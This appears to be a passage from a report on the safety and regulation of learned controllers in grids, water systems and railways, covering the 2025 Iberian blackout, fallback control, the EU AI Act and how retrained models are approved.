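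ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) gives the findings of the 49 experts who investigated the blackout. The table combines that report with Power Magazine's detailed summary, *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:22 | Power oscillates in two episodes. Operators damp the oscillations, but their measures raise the voltage. |
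| 12:32:00 | Voltage begins to rise quickly. Large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 MW. |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 MW of generation. |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz. |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW disconnects in several regions. |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe. |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect. |
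| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects, and the system collapses. |

Spain's renewable plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output. If plants absorb 20 units of reactive power for every 100 MW they generate, cutting their output by 500 MW removes 100 units of absorption just when the grid needs more, and a plant that disconnects absorbs none. NESO, Britain's system operator, explains that each disconnection made the high voltage worse because the grid also lost that generator's ability to regulate voltage.

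This feedback can be written as a simple sum. If each megawatt that disconnects causes another *g* megawatts to disconnect, an initial loss *L* grows to

*L* + *gL* + *g*²*L* + … = *L* / (1 − *g*),

provided *g* is below 1. With *g* = 0.5, the 355 MW lost near Granada would have doubled to 710 MW and stopped there. If *g* is 1 or more, the losses continue until something else intervenes. In Spain, each of the three main losses was larger than the one before it, though other causes contributed too. In total, the grid lost more than 2.5 GW of generation in about 78 seconds, which was roughly 8% of the demand that then went dark, on the figures that Digital Substation gives.

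Spain's grid had almost no margin between normal operation and the disconnection of generators. Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV, while the usual European maximum is 420 kV. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Some also disconnected below the voltage they were required to withstand, or without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. A comparable metro would let the ATO drive up to the point at which the brakes come on, and a different company would set that point for each train.

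The grid's last line of defence was automatic load shedding, which disconnects customers when generation falls short. It worked as designed on 28 April, but it was designed for falling frequency, and the trouble that day was rising voltage. Disconnecting customers leaves the lines more lightly loaded, which tends to raise the voltage further. Enlit World reports that, according to the Spanish government's 2025 investigation, load shedding may have contributed to the surge.

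Heavy rotating generators have inertia that slows changes in frequency, but a lack of them was mostly not to blame for the Iberian blackout. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), by British energy researchers, quotes the panel's finding that much more inertia wouldn't have kept the grid synchronised. It adds that Spain's operator had already identified the lack of voltage control by renewables and was waiting for the regulator to approve new rules.

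### Learned control of a grid

A grid's protection layer can disconnect almost anything, but no disconnection is safe in every situation. It therefore can't do what automatic train protection (ATP) does, and an operator who installs a learned controller can't assume that the protection layer will make every bad command harmless.

Most research on such controllers uses simulated grids. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) covers tasks such as emergency load shedding and changing how lines connect. RTE, the French transmission operator, has run competitions on changing line connections, called Learning to Run a Power Network. The controller usually acts every five minutes of simulated time, and a blackout ends the run. In a 2020 edition, an adversary also disconnected lines. A controller that does well in these competitions can handle overloads that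 develop gradually, but acting every five minutes, it could have made at most one decision during the 78 seconds in Spain.

DeepThermal, a controller that learned to optimise combustion from operating records, runs in four large coal-fired power stations in China, according to its developers. This is process control within a station. If the controller causes a shutdown, the grid loses one station, which the N-1 rule already covers. The same fault in many stations at once would be much more dangerous, and identical software makes simultaneous faults more likely.

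For a grid, the most promising part of the metro arrangement is checking commands in advance. A conventional program could simulate each switching action the learned controller proposes, and reject it unless the grid could still survive the loss of any one element. For a grid with 1,000 elements, that takes 1,000 simulations per proposal, or 10 seconds at a hundredth of a second each. Checking every pair of losses would take 499,500 simulations, or about 83 minutes.

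The check is reliable only if its model is accurate. In Spain, operators couldn't see most rooftop solar systems, many of which disconnected as the voltage rose. A simulation that left these out, and assumed that every generator's protection had the correct settings, would have made the grid look safer than it was. Proofs about neural networks that control a grid have the same weakness, because they cover only the limits in the model.

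Conventional controllers and human operators already run grids without a safe state, and a learned controller could turn out to be better than either. But its developers would have to show that its commands are good enough, which the metro arrangement spares the developers of a learned train driver from doing.

### Water that has already left the plant

Because water moves slowly, operators have time to correct many mistakes, but they may also discover a mistake hours after people have started drinking the affected water.

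Shutting down a water treatment plant doesn't bring back badly treated water that has already entered the pipes, whereas a train's brakes act on the same train that is in danger. If a plant supplies 500 m³ an hour and a dosing fault goes unnoticed for three hours, 1,500 m³ of badly treated water enters the pipes. Sensors can measure chlorine and cloudiness continuously, but standard laboratory tests for bacteria take about a day.

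Simple limits also fail to prevent some hazards. Disinfection depends on both the chlorine concentration and the contact time. The World Health Organization recommends at least 0.5 mg per litre after at least 30 minutes, which gives a product of 15. If a learned pump controller increases the flow by half to use cheap electricity, the contact time falls to 20 minutes and the product to 10, while the chlorine sensor still reads 0.5. A limit on flow would prevent this if the engineers thought to include one.

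Stopping a water treatment plant is safe at first. If the plant's tanks hold 5,000 m³, customers have water for another ten hours. Once the tanks are empty, hospitals and fire crews lose their water, and the fall in pressure can let dirty groundwater into leaking pipes. The operator may therefore decide to keep supplying water that might be unsafe and tell people to boil it. Railway engineers rarely face this kind of choice. Wastewater pumps are even harder to stop safely, because sewage keeps arriving and eventually overflows.

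Learned control is at an earlier stage in water systems than in cooling. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Optimization of Pumps in Water Distribution* (2020) used learning to choose pump settings in real time, because conventional optimisation was too slow for large networks. *Data-driven Predictive Energy Optimization in a Wastewater Pumping Station* (2019) proposed training a controller on a model of the station and letting it continue to learn on the real one. This would correct errors in the model, but the controller would then change after it had been tested.

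*GVFs in the Real World* (2023) studied a drinking-water plant, where the learned system made predictions but didn't control the plant. The data were noisy and incomplete, and the plant switched between modes such as normal production and backwashing, in which water flows backwards to clean the filters. A reading that is normal in one mode may be alarming in another, so even a simple monitor has to account for the plant's current mode.

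Much of the metro arrangement can still work locally, since a conventional device can cap the dose of a chemical, limit the flow or stop a pump before its tank runs dry. But stopping the whole water supply would not make it safe. A sensible first use of a learned controller is to choose when pumps run, within fixed limits on tank levels and flow.

### Substitutes for a stop

Engineers have other ways to limit the damage when a complete stop isn't safe.

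A grid can split into separate parts, called islands, so that a failure in one doesn't bring down the others. Each island then needs enough generation to meet its demand and must control its own voltage and frequency. An island with 1,000 MW of demand and 800 MW of generation has to disconnect 200 MW of demand within seconds. After the Iberian blackout, operators tried to restart several regions as islands, including Galicia and Andalucía, but the attempts failed and the regions had to draw power from their neighbours. Water operators can also close off a contaminated district, but its residents still need water.

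**Staged load reduction**, which removes load in small steps, is gentler than a blackout. It works particularly well in a data centre, where halving the computing roughly halves the heat. On a grid, it helps when generation is short but can make high voltage worse. It may also disconnect customers' rooftop solar panels, removing generation the grid needs. The expert panel recommends load shedding that accounts for this, and new defences against rapid changes in voltage.

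**Conventional fallback control.** In cooling systems, the best substitute for a safe stopped state is a return to the old controller, which is already installed and can run the building indefinitely. This works only if the building is still in a state from which the old controller can recover (the recoverable set). The learned controller may have been saving energy by running fewer chillers, for example, which uses up the margin the old controller needs. Some processes also have no good conventional controller. At ENEOS, the alternative to the learned controller was an operator adjusting valves every 15 minutes.

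HSE assumes that even in a well-designed system, an operator will fail to take the correct action one time in ten. A site that takes exceptional care over alarms and training may claim a failure rate of one in 100. Operators at ENEOS also get less practice at adjusting the valves the longer the learned controller runs without trouble, so the plant should rehearse having them take over.

Operators also need time to act. At 12:32 on the day of the blackout, about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. The rest could have absorbed more reactive power, but operators had to connect it by hand and couldn't do so before the collapse. The panel now recommends automatic switching. By contrast, an operator at a waterworks with ten hours of storage can repeat a measurement, call a chemist and still have hours left to decide.

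## Who approves a learned controller, and what happens when it is retrained?

No authority approves a learned controller on its own. A railway authority authorises a whole train or fixed installation, such as a line's signalling, including any learned components. In water, power and most industrial plants, the operator chooses the controller, and the regulator checks how the operator manages the risk.

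Retraining changes a component after somebody has approved it. If a protection layer keeps the system safe whatever the component does, the operator may be able to install the new version after routine tests. If safety depends on the component itself, as with an obstacle detector, the supplier has to produce most of the evidence again.

### Who signs for a train

A new main-line train in the EU needs the assessor's report and the proposer's declaration under the common safety method. A notified body also checks the train against European technical specifications, and a designated body checks it against national rules. An authorising entity then decides whether to authorise it. ERA, the EU's railway agency, makes that decision for trains that will run in several countries. For a train that stays in one country, the applicant can apply to the national authority instead. According to CER's *Revision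 of the ERA Regulation* (2026), a position paper from an association of European railways, ERA is also in charge of safety certificates and trackside approval.

Metros follow national law, so the roles vary, but someone still has to accept the whole line before it opens. Prior approval is less common outside the railway. The table gives the usual arrangement in Europe, though details differ between countries.

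| System | Who argues that it is safe | Who checks | Does anyone approve the controller in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main-line train | Manufacturer or operator | Assessor, notified body, designated body, authority | Yes, as part of the train |
| Major-hazard plant | Site operator | Independent functional safety assessor, safety regulator | Not normally |
| Power station | Owner | Grid operator | Only the station's behaviour where it connects to the grid |
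| Waterworks | Water supplier | Drinking-water regulator | Not normally |
| Data-centre cooling | Owner | Customers and insurers, if they ask | No |

HSE Network (2026) reports that the British regulator, HSE, believes whoever creates a risk is best placed to manage it. A company that installs a learned controller in its plant must assess the risk, including the risk of hacking, and reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. The people who know the plant best therefore make the decision, but the controller may go into use without anyone outside the company examining it.

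### What rail authorities expect

One of the few detailed positions from a rail authority is *Artificial intelligence* (2023), by the French safety authority EPSF. EPSF describes the note as an initial collection of thoughts and admits that it has no expertise in machine learning. It sets four requirements:

- The supplier must demonstrate how accurate each output is within a stated scope of use.
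- Somebody must monitor whether the component stays that accurate.
- After an accident, investigators must be able to reproduce what the component did.
- The people who use or investigate it must have the skills and tools to question its output.

EPSF illustrates the accuracy requirement with a camera system that classifies what is ahead as a human, animal, tree, rock, smoke or nothing. The train brakes for the first four. For smoke it speeds up to the permitted maximum, because stopping beside a fire could set the train alight. Mistaking a tree for a rock therefore doesn't matter, but mistaking a person for smoke could kill someone. The supplier needs separate accuracy figures for the distinctions that change what the train does, because an overall score would mix harmless errors with dangerous ones.

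EPSF wants learning to be frozen when the component enters service and a robust "black box" to record its inputs, so that accidents can be reproduced. It also asks whether freezing is necessary and whether it is enough. It expects investigators to determine quickly whether a model could be at fault, because the railway might have to suspend every identical unit. An operator that uses one model across its whole fleet could then lose its entire service.

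EPSF excludes models that make safety decisions themselves because they need more study. Its detailed requirements are for perception models that learn from labelled examples, so they don't directly address a driving controller that learned by trial and error. A learned controller supervised by automatic train protection (ATP) doesn't make the final safety decision, but EPSF doesn't discuss that arrangement.

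In a later paper, *Machine Learning Algorithm in Railway Safety Critical Applications*, Boucault, Bahloul and colleagues at EPSF find it hard to envisage a formal proof of a model's accuracy, so they assume that the safety argument will be partly statistical. They leave open how many tests would be enough, whether the railway's existing process for changes is adequate, and whether a model needs periodic recertification.

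Britain has decided against special rules for AI. The Office of Rail and Road's *Safe AI Innovation Action Plan 2026* (2026) says the regulator's role is "not to regulate AI itself" but to apply existing safety law to it. The plan promised a digital safety strategy by the end of September 2026 and, by the end of the year, updated guidance on how the law and the common safety method apply to AI. The strategy appeared on 28 September, according to the Office of Rail and Road's *Health and safety strategy* (2026). One of its planned aims was closer cooperation between manufacturers and operators, which learned components need because the manufacturer usually has the training data, while the operator sees what happens on the line.

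The regulator also plans to report by March 2027 on AI in the approval process itself. Applicants might use AI to generate evidence, and assessors might use it to evaluate that evidence. If both used similar models, they could overlook the same mistake.

The European Union Agency for Railways (ERA) doesn't appear to have published a position on authorising learned components. Its July 2026 statement, *Use of Artificial Intelligence on the ERA Website*, covers only the agency's website.

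### Why the EU's AI Act treats trains differently

The EU's AI Act applies most of its safety duties to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, under Annex III, or because it belongs to a regulated product, under Annex I. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard summarises Annex III as covering safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, a list that does not include railways.

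Main-line railways come under Annex I of the AI Act, which has two sections. The Act applies to products in Section A, such as lifts, together with existing product law, as a text from the Council of the EU explains. Hardly any of the Act applies directly to products under Section B, but the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules for the sector. The rail interoperability directive is in Section B, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists it among the laws the AI Act amends.

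Lawmakers did this because trains already had technical specifications, checking bodies and authorities, and they didn't want a second approval system alongside them. They have since extended this treatment to machinery through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the EU's Official Journal in July 2026. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the amending law moved the machinery regulation to Section B to avoid overlapping rules. EUROGIP, a French occupational-risk body, says that a machine maker should in principle no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

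The same law postponed the dates for high-risk systems. The table uses the new dates from Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

| Where the learned safety component works | Part of the AI Act | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| Water, gas, heating or electricity supply | Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Lift, pressure equipment or cableway | Annex I, Section A | 2 August 2028 |
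| Main-line train or industrial machine | Annex I, Section B | When sector rules adopt them |
| Metro train | Apparently neither annex | No date |

Metros fall outside the AI Act's high-risk categories because the interoperability directive excludes them and Annex III doesn't mention rail. In Ireland, the Commission for Railway Regulation oversees the AI Act for cableways but is still preparing for a possible role in rail. A learned component in a cable car could therefore have a firm legal deadline before one in a metro does.

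Whether a learned controller counts as a safety component depends partly on the equipment around it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published before the July amendment, gives the example of AI that improves combustion in a household gas appliance. Saving energy isn't a safety function, but the AI still counts as a safety component if, given the appliance's design, a failure of the AI could produce carbon monoxide or cause an explosion or fire. Software that only schedules the heating doesn't count, because its failure causes discomfort or higher bills.

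The guidelines cover products, but similar reasoning would give operators of infrastructure a legal incentive to install independent protection, because a failure of the optimiser might no longer endanger anyone if a separate device reliably prevented harm. The definition of a safety component is less clear for critical infrastructure, though. A recital in the AI Act describes safety components there as systems that protect people or equipment but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. A waterworks can't function without controlling its pumps, so a learned pump controller might not qualify, even if its failure could contaminate the water.

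If the controller qualifies under the infrastructure heading of Annex III of the AI Act, the supplier assesses its own compliance and no notified body is involved. The Act therefore adds documentation and legal duties for water and power, but it doesn't create the independent check that a train gets.

### Guidance for control systems and aircraft

In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and partner agencies issued joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. They advise operators to understand the risks, ask whether a task needs AI, test the AI under clear governance, and keep human oversight and fail-safe measures in place. They also warn against leaving safety decisions to large language models. The guidance is voluntary and does not require anyone to certify the controller. It mostly concerns security,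 which railway approval used to neglect.

Aviation has more detailed rules for the learning process, but they are unfinished. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues, 2023) describes an early European concept with a W-shaped process, meant to show that developers have found and corrected the errors in learning from data. The paper criticises the concept for not explaining how this process connects to the development of the whole aircraft. The US aviation regulator's 2024 roadmap separates AI that has finished learning from AI that continues to learn in service, so that the regulator can begin with the first, easier case.

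Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) report in *GURU* that the joint process standard from the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE is still in development. They see guidance in aviation, nuclear power and space converging on a design in which an independent monitor checks the learned component and a human can override it. This is evidence that other industries have reached an arrangement similar to the metro's. But the company behind the paper builds such systems. The guidance also ranges from research papers to a proposed rule, so it isn't a certification scheme.

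### Frozen, retrained or still learning

A railway authorises a particular configuration of a train. Under the EU's vehicle authorisation rules, anyone who wants to change that configuration must first analyse the effects. Some changes only need to be recorded, while others require a notification. A change requires a new authorisation if, for example, it could reduce the overall level of safety. The European Commission wants to simplify these rules. UNIFE (2026), which represents the suppliers, supports the aim but fears that the proposed amendments conflict with existing railway law.

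A frozen model fits this system well because the version in service is the one that assessors examined, and investigators can run it again after an accident. But it does not adapt as cameras age and lines change.

Periodic retraining replaces one frozen model with another. Each version can have its own number, tests and impact analysis, but its operating record starts from zero. For the fleet of 100 trains used earlier, the table shows the lowest dangerous failure rate that engineers could demonstrate with 95% confidence from each version's own record, if that version had no dangerous failures.

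| Time between retrainings | Hours in service per version | Lowest rate supported (per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 55,000 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 year | 657,000 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 5 years | 3.3 million | 9.1 × 10⁻⁷ |

A version replaced after a month doesn't run long enough to demonstrate even the 10⁻⁵ needed for SIL 1, and its operating record is complete only when it is about to be replaced. Running each new version in shadow mode first would provide the evidence before deployment, but would delay every release by the length of the test. Frequent retraining therefore works only if safety rests on something other than the model's record.

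A model that learns in service has no fixed configuration. Two trains that leave the depot with the same model might drive differently by the evening, and investigators would have to recover the exact version running at the time of an accident. Under the AI Act, a change to such a system doesn't count as a substantial modification, and needs no new assessment, if the provider specified it at the first conformity assessment. A supplier might specify that a pump controller can adjust its estimate of wear by up to 5%. This suits a few adjustable numbers much better than a large network, whose possible changes nobody can usefully describe in advance.

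### One retraining from start to finish

Conventional railway software is updated every few months or years because reassessment takes so long. Zeller and colleagues expect learned components to need updates throughout a train's life, when engineers find an anomaly, the environment changes, or a new law requires additional tests. Their "safe MLOps" process, designed for safe.trAIn's obstacle detector, combines machine-learning development with the EN 50126 life cycle. In 2023 it was a plan for an automated pipeline, and many of its steps had unsolved problems.

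Suppose an operator fits its trains with darker windscreens. EPSF says a change of tint can reduce a camera system's accuracy. The train's monitor flags more images as unfamiliar, and the operator collects them.

Engineers first revise the operational design domain and the hazard analysis. They might find that the darker glass matters little by day but hides people at dusk. Software can keep the hazard analysis consistent with the train's design, but Zeller and colleagues doubt it can replace safety experts in this work.

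The team then labels the new images, adds synthetic ones and retrains the model. A computer can rerun all the old tests overnight. Suppose the old model missed 100 of 10,000 test obstacles and the new one misses 80, having corrected 50 mistakes and introduced 30 others. If most of the 30 are people at dusk, the new model misses fewer obstacles overall, but the most important risk has increased. French law forbids a change that lowers the railway's overall level of safety, so someone has to decide whether the new misses matter more than the corrected ones.

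If the model fails its tests, the process sends the team back to retrain it, which creates a statistical trap. Take safe.trAIn's target of missing at most one obstacle in 100, and a test that requires 300 detections in a row. A model that misses exactly 1% has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the team produces 20 such models and gives each an independent test, the chance that at least one passes is

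1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

The team therefore needs a final test that it hasn't used to choose between models, and the safety case should record the failed attempts as well as the successful one.

Next, the new model goes into the complete software, which runs in simulation and then on the train's real computers and sensors. On the track, the software runs in shadow mode before it controls the train. Finally, an independent assessor reviews the updated safety case. The table shows how far a computer could renew each kind of evidence, based on the stages that Zeller and colleagues describe.

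| Evidence | Can a computer renew it? |
|---|---|
| Scores on existing test data | Yes |
| Checks for inconsistent labels | Mostly, but people decide the doubtful cases |
| Tests in simulation and on the train's computers | Largely, once engineers have built the test system |
| Proof that the new data represent the line | No accepted method |
| Hazard analysis | Only with safety experts |
| Track tests | No, the train has to run |
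| Links between claims and evidence in the safety case | Partly, but not the judgement that the evidence is enough |
| Independent assessment | No |

Most of the automatic evidence shows how the model performs in situations the engineers have already thought of. The slow steps are needed to find out whether the darker windscreen has created a new situation. Zeller and colleagues also leave open how assessors could reuse earlier results after a change. Unless assessors can do so, a small retraining could need nearly as much assessment as a new model.

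Going back to the old model isn't always safe. Its approval was based on the old windscreen, so the operator would also have to refit the old glass or restrict the trains to conditions in which the old model still works.

### When the learned part can change freely

A learned driver behind an ATP is a much easier case, because the braking calculation already allows for its worst speed command. The existing safety case can remain valid after retraining if

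- the controller has the same outputs, and independent equipment still limits all the dangerous ones,
- it gains no new access to the protection layer or its data,
- the protection doesn't have to act more often than its safety case allows, and
- the new way of driving doesn't put the brakes or sensors in conditions that the safety case excluded.

The impact analysis then consists of checking these conditions. If a controller chooses only the target speed, an operator could retrain, test and install it under a procedure that the assessor approves only once.

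The permission ends when a change breaks one of the conditions. If the new version also opens the doors, it has a dangerous output that a speed limit can't guard against. If it brakes later and harder, the wheels may slide and make the ATP's speed readings less reliable. The second change is easier to miss because the software's interface stays the same.

A checker for a learned perception system, such as CLEARSY's track checker, gives engineers the same freedom to retrain the network only where it catches every unsafe output. They could retrain the network without repeating the checker's proof, but the new version might more often propose a path through a person standing between the rails, and the checker can miss that person.

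Engineers can't predict every effect of a new driving style, so they should track how often the protection system acts after each release. Suppose a plant's safety case is based on one protective shutdown, or trip, in ten years. At that rate, the chance of at least one trip in a given month is about 0.8%, and the chance of two or more is about one in 29,000. Two trips in the first month after retraining would therefore be strong evidence that the new controller exceeds that rate, and a good reason to return to the old one while engineers investigate. A metro can apply the same test to emergency braking if it recorded how often the old controller triggered it.
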